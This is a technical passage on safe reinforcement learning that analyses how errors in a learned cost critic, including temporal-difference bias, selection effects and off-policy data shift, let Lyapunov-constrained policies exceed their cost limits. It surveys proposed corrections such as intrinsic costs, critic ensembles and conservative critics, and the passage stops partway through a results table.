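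In approximate policy iteration, the general method of improving a policy with an estimated value function, errors can affect the task objective more severely. Xie and Jiang note that the performance loss can grow with the square of 1/(1−γ), and that this rate is tight, whereas the residual bound on the constraint cost grows only in proportion to 1/(1−γ). The loss can grow faster because the method's target is the optimal policy, and part of the loss from each round carries over into the next.

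The argument still requires that, in every round, some policy satisfies the learned constraint. The baseline does so whenever its estimated cost is at most d0, even if its true cost is higher. Correcting the critic can leave no policy that satisfies the constraint. If the agent corrects its critic after the first round, it finds that the baseline's cost is 2.31 and computes ε̃ = −0.13. At h the agent has only one action, so the left side of the constraint is 0 and no policy satisfies it. The bound then does not apply to the next policy.

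### A bound in terms of the critic error

Residuals are convenient for a proof, but a statement about accuracy usually concerns the error itself. Let e(x,a) be the critic error, the estimate Q̂(x,a) minus the true cost value Q_D(x,a), and let ē(x) be its average over the baseline's actions. Since the true cost value has no residual,

r(x,a) = γ · Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) · ē(x′) − e(x,a).

Telescoping ē along the new policy's path in the same way as V̂ gives the discounted sum of residuals as

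−ē(x0) + E( Σ_t γ^t · Σ_a (π_B(a|x_t) − π(a|x_t)) · e(x_t,a) ).

If the error is at most η in either direction for every state and action, the first term is at most η. The second depends on how much the two policies differ. Let TV be the largest total variation distance between them at any state. Each step then adds at most 2·η·TV, so

excess over the limit ≤ η + 2·η·TV/(1−γ).

The first η comes from the start state, where an underestimate inflates the allowance. The rest comes from misjudged differences between actions.

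For γ = 0.99, a limit of 10 and η = 0.1, a policy that changes at most a tenth of its decisions in any state (TV ≤ 0.1) has a true cost of at most 10 + 0.1 + 2 = 12.1. For an unrestricted update, TV can be 1 and the bound rises to 30.1. The residual form gives a slightly lower bound in this case, because no residual can exceed (1+γ)·η = 0.199, so the cost is at most 10 + 0.199/(1−γ) = 29.9. The table shows the smaller of the two bounds in each case.

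| Largest TV distance from the baseline | Bound for γ = 0.99 | Bound for γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.3 | 12.1 |
| 0.1 | 12.1 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 29.9 | 209.9 |

A small example comes within 0.03 of the 29.9. An agent drives on a road with a smooth lane, which has a constraint cost of 0.0786 per step, and a rough lane, which has a constraint cost of 0.3018 per step. Each run begins in a start state that has no cost and no choice of action, and then moves to the rough lane. From then on, the agent chooses at each step which lane to drive in next. The baseline always chooses the smooth lane and has a true cost of 8.

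Choosing the rough lane once raises the true expected cost by 0.221. Suppose the critic underestimates the cost from the start state by 0.1 and, in the rough lane, overestimates the cost of the smooth choice by 0.1 and underestimates the cost of the rough choice by 0.1. Then V̂(x0) is 7.9, and ε̃ is 0.01 · 2.1 = 0.021. The rise also appears to be only 0.021, so the agent is permitted to stay in the rough lane forever, at a true cost of 29.88. The estimates are all close to 8, so each error is little more than 1%.

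Keeping the excess below 0.5, or 5% of the limit, therefore requires a small critic error, at most 0.024 if TV is 0.1 and at most 0.0025 for an unrestricted update.

### Keeping the policy change small

The partial update that Chow and colleagues suggested in 2018 limits TV directly. Moving a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the new policy changes at most a fraction α of the decisions in any state, so α = 0.1 guarantees the 12.1 in the table. The mixed policy also satisfies the learned constraint as long as ε̃ is not negative. If ε̃ is negative, the mixed policy achieves only a fraction α of the required reduction, and the bound no longer applies as it stands.

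For the Gaussian policies that Chow and colleagues used for continuous actions, shifting the mean of a one-dimensional action by a quarter of its standard deviation gives a TV of about 0.1. Deterministic policies, as in standard DDPG, are harder to cover because any change of action makes TV equal to 1.

The bound can use a limit on the slope of the critic error instead of TV. If the error changes by at most K per unit of action and the new action is within a distance δ of the baseline's, the excess is at most η + K·δ/(1−γ). In the earlier speed example, the critic had a slope of 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the agent raised its speed by 0.4. The critic therefore underestimates the additional cost by 0.45 · 0.4 = 0.18 per step, which adds up to 18 if γ = 0.99 and the same mistake occurs at every step.

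Either form can give the tighter bound, depending on the critic. A critic with a residual of 0.001 everywhere has an error of 0.1 everywhere, because the residuals add up over 100 discounted steps. For this critic, the residual form limits the excess to 0.1, but the error form allows 2.1 at a TV of 0.1. Xie and Jiang describe the same loosening in analyses of the task objective, where converting value errors into the quantities that an algorithm minimises adds at least one more factor of 1/(1−γ).

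### Runs that end at a random time

In the 2018 algorithms, which have no discount factor, errors in the stopping-time network Q̂_T matter as well. With T̂(x) for its average over the baseline's actions and ε̂ = (d0 − V̂(x0)) / T̂(x0) for the estimated auxiliary cost, the residuals of the two networks are

r_D(x,a) = d(x) + Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) · V̂(x′) − Q̂(x,a),

r_T(x,a) = 1 + Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) · T̂(x′) − Q̂_T(x,a).

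The function to telescope is now the learned Lyapunov function, V̂(x) + ε̂·T̂(x), which equals d0 at the start state by construction. If both networks output 0 at the terminal state and the new policy satisfies the learned constraint at every state it visits, the same steps give

D_π(x0) ≤ d0 + E( Σ_t ( r_D(x_t,a_t) + ε̂ · r_T(x_t,a_t) ) ), following π until the run ends.

In the earlier example, where the network predicts half of the true 40 steps, ε̂ is 0.1 instead of 0.05 and r_T is 0.5 at every step. If the cost critic is exact and the new policy's runs still last 40 steps on average, the excess is at most 40 · 0.1 · 0.5 = 2. If they last 60 steps on average, it is at most 3. The bound grows with the length of the new policy's runs, which the baseline's data may not show.

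The cost critic's residual at each step adds in full to the amount by which the true cost can exceed the limit. In some experiments, Chow and colleagues set a limit of 1 for 100-step episodes. An average residual of 0.01 adds up to 1 over such an episode, so the true cost can reach 2, twice the limit.

### What distillation and averaging add

The bounds so far assume that the new policy satisfies the learned constraint exactly. If it violates the constraint by v(x) at state x, the discounted bound increases by the average of v under the new policy's occupancy, divided by 1−γ.

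Policy distillation causes such misses when the policy network does not reproduce the permitted action probabilities. At each state, the miss is at most the total variation distance between the network's policy and the permitted one, times the difference between the highest and lowest cost estimates across actions. The network from the previous section that plays fast with probability 0.15 misses the constraint by 0.039 · 0.9 = 0.035. Over its 8.81 discounted visits to s, this miss adds 0.31 to the bound. The network's true cost is 0.12 below the bound because some of the allowance at h is unused.

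A low distillation loss protects only weakly against exceeding the cost limit. A Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.002 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.063. At that distance, if the cost estimates of the actions differ by 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the excess can reach 3.2.

Parameter projection averages the constraint over the baseline's states, but the bound requires the average over the new policy's states. In the appendix to their 2018 paper, Chow and colleagues accounted for the same shift when they used exact values to bound the change in task cost after an update. Their correction grows with the length of the run and the total variation distance between the two policies.

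For the discounted learned constraint, the correction is at most 2·γ·TV²·R/(1−γ)², where R is the largest difference between the cost estimates of two actions in any state. With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.5, this bound is about 1 for a TV of 0.01 but 99 for a TV of 0.1. Averaging can therefore raise the true cost far more than the critic error itself does, unless the policy changes very little in each round.

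The linear approximation of the constraint can push the cost further over the limit. In action projection, if the slope of the cost critic changes by at most H per unit of action, an action at distance δ from the baseline's can exceed the learned constraint by up to H·δ²/2. With H = 1, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the excess can total 0.5 over a run, even if the critic is exact.

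## How does temporal-difference learning misjudge costs, and in which direction?

The direction of the cost critic's errors matters as much as their size, because only positive residuals can push the true cost over the limit. Temporal-difference learning produces errors in both directions, but several of its weaknesses tend to make the critic underestimate costs.

### How errors enter the training target

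After a step from x to x′ with action a, the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q̂(x,a) ← Q̂(x,a) + κ · (d(x) + γ · V̂(x′) − Q̂(x,a)),

where the step size κ is between 0 and 1. The difference in brackets is the temporal-difference error. Its average over the possible next states is the Bellman residual r(x,a), so an estimate stops changing, on average, when its residual is 0.

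The target contains the critic's own estimate V̂(x′), not the true cost from x′. If V̂(x′) is too low by 1, the target is too low by γ. With γ = 0.99, a state that always leads to x′ after 50 steps gets an estimate about 0.6 too low, even though the residual is 0 at every one of those steps.

The agent could avoid this by averaging the total costs of complete runs, but these totals vary much more. SPPO uses a compromise, generalized advantage estimation, whose weight Chow and colleagues tuned by grid search. If the agent trains the critic on targets computed this way, with the common weight of 0.95, an error of −1 in every estimate lowers the target by 0.83 instead of 0.99.

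### Where the errors come from

Sampling noise arises because each step shows only one of the possible next states. Suppose an action leads to a hazard with probability 1/100, and the hazard has a cost of 50. The expected cost is 0.5, but there is a 61% chance that 50 samples of the action include no hazard, which makes the estimate 0. These errors average out to 0 over many datasets, but when costs are rare, an underestimate is more likely than an overestimate.

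A network with too little capacity to distinguish two states gives both the same cost estimate. If their true costs are 4 and 12, and the lower-cost state appears three times as often in the data, the single estimate that minimizes mean squared error is 6. The critic therefore underestimates the dangerous state's cost by half.

**Incomplete training.** Networks usually start with estimates near 0 and constraint costs are never negative, so incomplete training tends to leave the estimates too low. For a policy with a cost of 0.08 at every step, the true discounted total is 8 at γ = 0.99, but an estimate that starts at 0 reaches only 5.07 after 100 full backups of every state.

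**Lagging targets.** Many algorithms compute the target with an older copy of the network, which makes training more stable. The 2018 experiments used only five versions of the target for each baseline. Even if the critic had fitted each version perfectly, it would have counted the new baseline's cost for five steps and the old baseline's cost after that. If the new baseline raises the cost of a 100-step episode from 3 to 5, with the increase spread evenly over the steps, fitting all five versions raises the estimate only from 3 to 3.1.

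A critic that lags behind the policy underestimates cost when the baseline's cost is rising, which happens when a feasible agent gradually uses up its allowance. It overestimates cost when the policy is becoming safer.

### A bound on the average error

There is a bound on the final error for a simpler kind of critic, which is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. The agent trains it only on the baseline's own steps, until its estimates settle. The analysis by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997) leads to

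error of the learned critic ≤ 1/√(1−γ²) · error of the best possible linear critic.

Both errors are root mean squares taken over states, weighted by how often the baseline visits each one in the long run. The factor is 7.1 for γ = 0.99 and 22.4 for γ = 0.999.

To prove the bound, let E be the learned critic's error and B the error of the best linear critic. Training settles on a critic that stays the same after one Bellman backup followed by the best linear fit to the result. In this average, the backup multiplies errors by at most γ and the fit never enlarges them, so the learned critic is at most γE away from the best one. The best critic's own error is at right angles to every linear critic, so Pythagoras' theorem gives E² ≤ B² + γ²E², which rearranges to the bound. Training on sums with a weight of 0.95 replaces γ with 0.83 and lowers the bound's factor from 7.1 to 1.8.

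A small root-mean-square error does little to ensure that a constraint holds at every state. The root-mean-square error can be 0.1 even if the error is 10 in a state that accounts for one visit in 10,000, and the new policy may visit that state far more often. In the earlier example with a limit of 10 and a baseline cost of 8, the auxiliary cost was only 0.02.

The bound also does not give the direction of the errors. If one of the features is a constant, training converges to a point where the average residual over the baseline's visits is exactly 0. Unless the fit is perfect, some residuals are positive, and a policy that visits those states more often can exceed the limit. The bound does not cover neural networks or actions that the baseline never takes.

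### Underestimation by taking a minimum

Noise that is 0 on average can still produce a bias. Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 5, and each estimate has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The smallest of the ten estimates is 3.46 on average, because it belongs to the action with the most negative noise.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes how noise makes a cost critic trained by Q-learning underestimate costs, because its target uses the lowest estimated cost at the next state. Even small noise can lead to a much larger error over a run. If every state has ten equally costly actions and every update has fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the underestimate is 0.015 per step, which can accumulate to 1.5 at γ = 0.99.

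None of the cost critics in Chow and colleagues' algorithms has this problem, because their targets are computed from the current policy's actions rather than the action with the lowest estimated cost. Safe DQN's task critic takes a minimum over the permitted policies, so it can underestimate the task cost, but this affects performance, not whether the policy stays within the constraint limit.

### Underestimation by selection

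The policy update can favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates, even if the training target is unbiased. This affects all six algorithms.

Suppose ten alternative actions would all help with the task, and each truly raises the expected cost by 0.10, while the constraint allows a rise of 0.02. The critic's errors in estimating these rises are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. Each action has only a 5.5% chance of appearing to meet the constraint in full, but there is a 43% chance that at least one does. The agent may then switch to that action completely. If the critic is right about the states that follow, the action's residual is at least 0.08. The residual bound depends on the actions the new policy chooses, so errors that average 0 over all ten actions do not help.

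Safe DQN and safe DPI make this selection in their linear program. The 2019 algorithms make it through the critic's gradients, since both projections correct the policy in the direction that lowers the estimated cost. Running the new policy produces data that can correct the selected action's estimate, but the next update selects again among estimates that still contain errors.

Gao and colleagues adapt an argument for this effect from TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions. Two small updates start from the same policy and aim only to reduce its cost. One follows an exact critic and gives policy π, while the other follows the learned critic and gives π̂. The learned estimate for π̂ is at most that for π, because the second update minimised the learned critic's estimate. The true cost of π is at most that of π̂, because the first update minimised the true cost. So if the learned critic is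 unbiased for π, its estimate for π̂ is at most the true cost of π̂. The argument fails if the learned critic overestimates the cost of π by enough, and it covers only updates that minimise cost, such as those an agent makes after breaking the limit.

### How large is the bias in practice?

Gao and colleagues found that the critic consistently underestimated costs in both CPO and PID Lagrangian, a version of the Lagrangian method that adjusts its weight with a feedback controller. During training, they compared the critic's estimates for various states with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The tasks came from Safety Gym, where simulated robots navigate around hazards, and from the MuJoCo physics simulator, where they run under a speed limit. Gao and colleagues show the gap only as curves over training, so it is hard to compare with an allowance such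 as ε̃.

The experiment does not identify the cause. The Q-learning explanation does not apply to either algorithm, because both evaluate the current policy from its own runs and take no minimum over actions. Selection, incomplete training and lag could all contribute. The measurements also concern the cost of states, whereas the left side of the Lyapunov constraint depends on differences between actions.

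### Adding a cost near known hazards

To correct the bias, Gao and colleagues propose Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE). The agent stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a constraint cost. It then gives every state x an additional "intrinsic" cost i(x), which is higher the closer x is to the stored states:

i(x) = √( Σ_j 0.001 / (l_j² + 0.001) ),

where l_j is the distance from x to its j-th nearest stored state, and the sum covers the nearest ten. Before normalisation, i(x) is 3.16 if x coincides with all ten, 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 from each and 0.1 at a distance of 1. The agent measures distances after compressing the states with a random projection, which makes the search cheaper.

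The critic's training target becomes d(x) + w·i(x) + γ·V̂(x′). If the critic fits this target exactly, its residual with respect to the real constraint cost is −w·i(x), which is never positive, as the residual bound requires. In practice, the fit has some error, so the residual is non-positive only where w·i(x) is larger than that error. The protection is therefore strongest near hazards the agent has already encountered and almost absent far from them.

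The weight w also shrinks. After the n-th update, the agent sets it to

max(0, γⁿ · (w − κ·b/i(x))),

where b is the critic's estimate minus the cost observed in recent runs. An underestimate raises the weight and an overestimate lowers it, so the method aims for an unbiased critic and not for a cautious one. The factor γⁿ reduces the correction over time even if the bias remains. With γ = 0.99, it is below 0.01 after 500 updates.

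Gao and colleagues prove that the critic converges to the correct values, but only for a table with one entry per state and action, each updated infinitely often. They also prove that the true cost after an update is at most

d0 − I + √(2φ) · γ · A / (1−γ)²,

where I is the discounted total of the weighted intrinsic cost, φ limits the policy change, and A is the largest expected change in cost, at any state, from following the new policy for one step. With their settings of φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 1,400 times A, so A = 0.1 would allow an excess of up to 140 over a limit of 25. The proof uses the old policy's exact cost values, so the critic error does not appear in the bound at all.

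The experimental results are better than this bound suggests. Gao and colleagues trained on eight tasks for 10 million steps, with six random seeds each and a cost limit of 25. The measured bias came close to 0. They report no violations during training on the four running tasks and far fewer violations than with the other algorithms on the four navigation tasks, though they do not claim to have eliminated them there.

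They also replaced the intrinsic cost with fixed constants. This reduced performance, and a constant of 5 led to more frequent violations than a constant of 3. In the Lyapunov method, adding a constant cost k to every step's target would lower every residual by k, which protects against any fitting error up to k. But it would also add k/(1−γ) to the baseline's estimated cost, which has the same effect as lowering the limit by that amount. At γ = 0.99, protecting against a residual of 0.01 uses up 1 unit of the limit.

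### Combining several critics

TD3 trains two critics and uses the more pessimistic estimate, which is the higher one for costs. In the example with ten actions, taking the higher of two independent estimates for each action raises the expected minimum from 3.46 to about 4.33, still below the true value of 5. Gao and colleagues tested this approach with PID Lagrangian on two navigation tasks and found that it reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. They attribute the remaining underestimation to correlated errors between the two networks.

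*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several cost critics on a fixed dataset. The agent judges safety by the average of their estimates plus k times the standard deviation. According to the paper, a reward critic only needs to rank actions correctly, but a cost critic whose estimates are too low can make an unsafe policy look acceptable.

A higher estimate for an action lowers its residual, but a higher estimate for the next state raises it. Raising every estimate by the same amount therefore changes the residuals very little, so higher estimates do not guarantee non-positive residuals. For the Lyapunov constraint, the margin has to be larger for the new policy's actions than for the baseline's.

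The standard deviation across critics can provide a larger margin for actions with little data, because the critics' estimates tend to vary more for those actions. Suppose the critics underestimate the cost of an alternative action by 0.08 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and estimate the cost of the baseline's action correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the margin is k = 2 standard deviations, the margins are 0.10 and 0.02, and the difference of 0.08 exactly corrects the comparison. But if all the critics have the same error, their estimates vary little and the margin is too small.

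### Changing the actions but not the critic

*Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* describes an early fix for safe DQN that leaves the cost critic's target unchanged. A separate group of networks predicts the probability that a sequence of actions will violate the constraint. Each network trains on a different resample of the data, and randomly switching off some of its units gives further predictions. The agent executes the sequence with the lowest weighted sum of the mean and standard deviation of these predictions. The paper lists a weight of −2000 for the standard deviation, which, taken literally, would favour uncertain actions.

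In a grid world with fixed obstacles, the new agent stayed within the limit from the first episodes, while safe DQN did so only at the end of training. Safe DQN was also slow to become safe on a 16-by-16 grid with eight moving obstacles. But the new agent also used a transformer network as a memory, and the experiments do not separate the transformer's effect from that of the uncertainty estimates.

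This repair does not make the cost critic's residuals non-positive or directly reduce them. It can prevent some harmful actions, but the residual bound does not apply to the resulting behaviour, because the executed actions no longer come from the policy that satisfies the Lyapunov constraint.

### A correction in the opposite direction

Some researchers worry more about overestimated costs, which can stop an agent from exploring. In *Safety Modulation*, Zhang and Guo (2025) train a cost critic to scale down rewards when the expected total cost approaches the limit. To prevent overestimation, they add a penalty of λ times the squared estimate to the critic's training loss and cap the estimate at the limit when they use it.

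In the Lyapunov method, such a penalty would make the residuals positive. If the agent holds the target fixed during each update, the estimate that minimizes the penalized loss is the target divided by 1+λ. The residual is then λ·Q̂, which is positive wherever the estimate is above 0. For a policy with a cost of 0.08 at every step and γ = 0.99, a penalty of only λ = 0.01 halves the estimated total cost from 8 to 4.

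## What changes when the cost critic is trained on data from older policies?

A replay buffer lets the agent reuse each step many times, which Chow and colleagues list as an advantage of their off-policy algorithms over CPO. But those steps come from older policies, so the critic may fit states and actions that the agent no longer encounters and give poor estimates for the ones it is about to encounter.

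### Three distributions

The buffer distribution μ describes how often each state-action pair appears in the training batches. The error at the start state, D_πB(x0) − V̂(x0), equals the average residual under the baseline's occupancy ρ_B, divided by 1−γ. The new policy's occupancy ρ_π determines the violation through the residual bound derived earlier.

Training tries to make the squared residuals small on average under μ, whereas the violation depends on the signed residuals under ρ_π. To connect the two, multiply and divide by μ:

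Σ ρ_π(x,a) · r(x,a) = Σ μ(x,a) · (ρ_π(x,a)/μ(x,a)) · r(x,a).

The fraction is the density ratio, and its largest value C is called the concentrability coefficient. An average is never larger than the root mean square, and no ratio exceeds C, so

excess over the limit ≤ (1/(1−γ)) · √(C · average of r² under μ).

In the two-state example, suppose 2% of the buffer's steps are "fast" steps from s, 2% are steps from h, and the rest are "safe" steps. If the critic estimates the cost of fast as 0.3 instead of 0.9, the mean squared residual is only 0.02 · 0.6² = 0.0072. The new policy plays fast in 25.6% of its discounted steps, so C is 0.256/0.02 = 12.8. The bound on the excess is then √(12.8 · 0.0072)/0.1 = 3.04. The signed residuals add up to 1.54, and the actual excess is 1.31. The bound is loose here because it uses squared residuals, and the residual is large on a quarter of the new policy's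 steps and 0 on the others.

If the buffer contains no fast steps at all, C is infinite and a training loss of 0 guarantees nothing.

C also depends on a policy that the agent chooses only after training the critic, so proofs usually assume a bound on C for every policy the agent might choose. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, take the worst case over all sequences of policies. They show that their coefficient is at most L·M if no policy can make any state more than L times as likely as it is in the data, and the data include every action with probability above 1/M in every state. Their example of failure is a "combination lock", where only one sequence of actions leads to the goal. With two actions at each of 20 steps, a random policy would reach the goal about once in a million runs.

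### Fresh data from the baseline are not enough

The agent could discard the buffer and train only on the baseline's steps, which would make μ equal to ρ_B. As the two-state example showed, this does not help if the baseline never takes the fast action. The cost estimate for that action can stay near 0, and the agent then switches to it completely. Only the next round's data can correct the estimate, after the agent has already broken the limit.

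Small updates help more here than fresh data alone. If the agent moves a tenth of the way towards always playing fast, the true cost is 0.83, within the limit, and the next critic has real data on fast. Later rounds are easier still. In the exact iteration, the second update raises the probability of fast from 0.111 to 0.122, so the density ratio for fast is 1.09.

Old data can even be better than fresh data when an earlier policy tried the fast action, because the buffer then contains evidence about that action that the current baseline cannot produce.

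Cost estimates can be wrong even for actions that the data cover. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup prove in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) that tabular Q-learning on a fixed batch converges to the optimal values of an environment whose transition probabilities are the frequencies observed in the batch. If a dangerous action happened to cause no harm each time it was tried in the batch, it is harmless in that environment, and more training on the same batch cannot change this.

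### Convergence to a bad estimate, or none

Function approximation adds another problem, which would remain even with unlimited data. The same weight affects the cost estimates for several states, and the mix of states in the buffer determines which of them influence that weight most.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the baseline moves to state A or state B with equal probability at every step. A has a constraint cost of 0 and B a cost of 0.16, so the true cost values are 7.92 and 8.08. The critic has a single weight w and estimates w for A and 1.05·w for B. At w = 7.8, both estimates would be within 0.12 of the true values, an error of about 1.5%.

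Temporal-difference learning does not find this weight. The target for A is 0.99 · 1.025·w, slightly more than w, so every step from A pushes w up. Steps from B pull it back once w exceeds about 4.5. The result depends on how many steps of each kind the buffer holds:

| Share of steps that start in B | Estimate for A (true value 7.92) | Estimate for B (true value 8.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.04 | 5.29 |
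| 50%, as under the baseline | 7.55 | 7.92 |
| 35% | 17.46 | 18.34 |
| 25% | grows without bound | grows without bound |

The error in the first row is the dangerous one because, with a limit of 10 and a start in A, the agent would compute an auxiliary cost of 0.050 instead of 0.021.

The error bound for linear critics in the previous section rules out such results only when the critic is trained on the baseline's own data. The proof relies on a Bellman backup shrinking errors on average, which it does if the average weights each state by how often the baseline visits it. With other weights, applying a backup and then fitting the critic to the result can increase the errors.

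Baird's *Residual Algorithms* (1995) gives the classic example of divergence, in which the estimates grow without bound even though a linear critic could represent the true values exactly. Kolter's *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (2011) shows that the error at the TD fixed point can also be arbitrarily large, even when the best linear critic is very close to the true values.

Target networks slow this divergence. While the target stays fixed, the critic solves an ordinary regression problem, which cannot diverge, but each refresh of the target starts a new regression. With 25% of the steps from B and a perfect fit each time, the estimate for A starts at 0, passes the correct value after about 170 refreshes, and reaches 112 after 1,000. The 2018 experiments used five refreshes per baseline, so 1,000 refreshes would span 200 baselines, and a short test could easily fail to show the divergence.

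Random sampling from a large buffer makes successive updates less correlated and keeps the training distribution from changing abruptly. Adding recent steps also brings that distribution closer to the baseline's occupancy. If the agent replaced half of the buffer that has 25% of its steps from B with fresh baseline steps, B's share would rise to 37.5%. Training would then converge, but to an estimate of 13.5 for A.

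Baird's remedy was to adjust both the target and the estimate to minimise the squared error between them. This is stable, but with only one observed next state per step, the squared error also includes γ² times the variance of V̂(x′). The critic can reduce that term by giving hazardous and harmless next states similar estimates, which is a problem because a cost critic needs to distinguish them.

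These examples use linear critics, and a large network can behave better or worse. Chow and colleagues used replay successfully, though they note that the shift in off-policy data makes it harder to control the constraint tightly.

### Reweighting old runs

Importance weighting corrects the mismatch between the old and new policies. To estimate the new policy's cost from the old policy's runs, the agent multiplies each run's total cost by the product of π(a|x)/π_old(a|x) over the run's steps, then averages the results. This estimate is unbiased if the agent has the old policy's action probabilities and the old policy had a nonzero probability of taking every action that the new one might take.

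Le and colleagues note that the variance of importance weighting is often high. Suppose the old policy chooses each of two actions with probability 0.5, and the new one chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The average squared weight is then 1.04 per step and 1.04^100 ≈ 50 for a 100-step run, so 1,000 old runs are about as informative as roughly 20 new ones. If the new policy's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the average squared weight for a 100-step run is 2.8 million.

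The cost critics in Chow and colleagues' algorithms avoid these products because their one-step target already uses the current policy's next action. The only remaining correction is for how often each state and action appears in training. The correct weight is the density ratio ρ_π/μ, which the agent has to estimate. This ratio is infinite for "fast" if the buffer contains no "fast" steps.

### Fitted evaluation of the constraint

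Fitted Q evaluation, which Le and colleagues introduced, keeps the policy fixed and solves a series of regressions. In round k, it assigns each stored step the target d + γ·Q_{k−1}(x′, π(x′)) and fits a new function Q_k to all the targets. This resembles training with a target network, except that each regression finishes before the targets change.

With enough data, the error in the estimated cost is, with high probability, at most

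(γ^½/(1−γ)^(3/2)) · ( √β · (2b + ε) + 2·γ^(K/2)·c_max/(1−γ)^½ ).

Here β is their concentrability coefficient, ε is a statistical error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size, K is the number of rounds, and c_max is the largest cost per step. The term b measures, in the worst case, how well the function class can represent a backup of any of its own members. Le and colleagues say that b cannot be estimated in general.

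At γ = 0.99, the factor in front is 995. Even if the data match perfectly (β = 1) and b is 0, ε must be below 0.0005 to keep the error under 0.5. If the cost per step is at most 1, the last term falls below 0.1 after about 2,400 rounds.

Their full algorithm alternates between this evaluation and policy learning with a weight on the constraint cost. It returns a mixture of policies and picks one at random for each run, so some policies in the mixture may exceed the limit if others compensate. The theorem assumes b = 0 and bounds the true constraint cost by the limit, plus the evaluation error, plus 2(V̄+ω)/B, where B is a cap on the weight, ω is a stopping tolerance, and V̄ is the largest task cost per step plus B times the largest constraint cost per step. Because V̄ grows with B, the last term as printed stays above twice the largest constraint cost per step however large B is. In their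 grid-world test, the limit on the probability of falling into a hole is 0.1, and this term adds more than 2 to the bound.

The experiments went much better. In the grid world, the data were 5,000 runs of a poor policy, and the returned policy always met the limit, which was about 75% of that policy's cost. In a car-racing simulator with images as states, the data were about 94,000 steps from 1,500 runs. The limits on braking and on distance from the lane's centre were 75% of an unconstrained agent's costs. The mixture broke the braking limit in several early iterations and then met both limits. In the car simulator, fitted evaluation also estimated constraint costs much more accurately than three methods based on importance weights, but in the grid world it was only about as accurate as the best of them.

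For the Lyapunov method, this is most useful for V̂(x0), because V̂(x0) evaluates one fixed policy. The left side of the constraint still requires accurate differences between actions, including actions missing from the data.

### Critics that overestimate on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic to overestimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. They add a term to the squared loss that raises the estimates for the current policy's actions and lowers those for the buffer's actions, with weight α. For a table, setting the derivative of this loss to 0 gives

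estimate = target + α · (π(a|x)/μ(a|x) − 1),

where μ(a|x) is the share of the buffer's steps at x that take action a. Actions that π prefers more than the data do get a surcharge and a negative residual. Actions that it prefers less get a discount. Averaged over π's own actions, the correction is never negative.

The conservative term is a sensible correction for a critic that evaluates the actions π selects. In the Lyapunov constraint, however, the critic evaluates the baseline, and the actions that matter are those the baseline avoids. Suppose 2% of the buffer's steps at s are fast, the baseline always chooses the safe action, and α is 0.5. The estimate for fast falls from 0.9 to 0.48, and the estimate for safe rises from 0 to 0.10. The agent then chooses fast with probability 0.24, at a true cost of 1.75, so the conservative term has caused the violation. To prevent this, the term would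 have to raise the estimates for the new policy's actions.

In the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, the agent looks for an action whose estimate from the critic is at most (1−γ) times the unused failure allowance. This is the formula for the Lyapunov auxiliary cost, but here it caps the estimate itself instead of a difference from the baseline. With γ = 0.99 and a permitted failure probability of 0.03, the cap is at most 0.0003. The agent samples up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate, even if none meets the cap, so it also tends to choose actions that the critic underestimates.

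They prove that, with high probability, the new policy's failure probability is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1−γ) + √(2δ)·γ·A/(1−γ)².

Here χ is the permitted probability, ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the critic's average overestimate of how much an action raises the risk. δ is the limit on the policy change, and A is the largest expected rise in risk at any state. Δ is an input to this bound. If the critic is too low by 0.001 on average, the bound rises by 0.1, more than three times the permitted 0.03. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term alone exceeds 1 once A is above 0.0007.

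In five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced the catastrophic failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Failures still occurred with χ set to 0. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute them mainly to the critic's error early in training, an error they say their theory cannot precisely account for. The failure rate fell below the threshold after about 500 episodes.

### Staying close to the data

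Guo, Zheng and colleagues combine a pessimistic critic with a restriction on the policy in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (2025), earlier titled *Don't Trade Off Safety*. A diffusion model, a network that generates samples by removing noise, learns to imitate the actions in the fixed dataset. A penalty then keeps the new policy close to this model, which directly limits the density ratios.

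This critic's loss raises the estimates for the policy's actions without lowering any others. With a tabular critic, the estimate becomes the target plus α·π(a|x)/(2·μ(a|x)), so no residual is positive. In the two-state example with α = 0.1, the baseline's estimated cost rises from 0 to 0.51, the agent plays fast with probability 0.06, and the true cost is 0.52. This removes the violation, along with about half of the allowance.

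The agent computes an upper bound on the cost from four critics, with a margin of two standard deviations. It uses this bound only to decide whether the next update should improve task performance, reduce the cost or do both, so no condition applies at each state. In the fully offline version, the agent estimates the cost from the start state by averaging over random states in the dataset. Guo and colleagues assume that these states resemble the start states, which brings the distribution mismatch back into the check against the cost limit.

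The first result bounds the policy's cost by the data-collecting policy's cost plus a term that depends on the distance between the two policies. With γ = 0.99, costs of up to 1 and a distance of 0.01, that term is at least 1,414, although no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. The second result bounds the constraint violation by terms proportional to the critic's error and to 1/√T after T updates. It assumes finitely many states, diverse data and a critic class that can represent every backup. Its proof also omits the penalty that keeps the policy near the data. Neither proof covers the upper bound computed from the four critics.

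The measured costs are more encouraging. The table below uses a limit of 10 per episode, and Guo and colleagues count values up to 1 as safe.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
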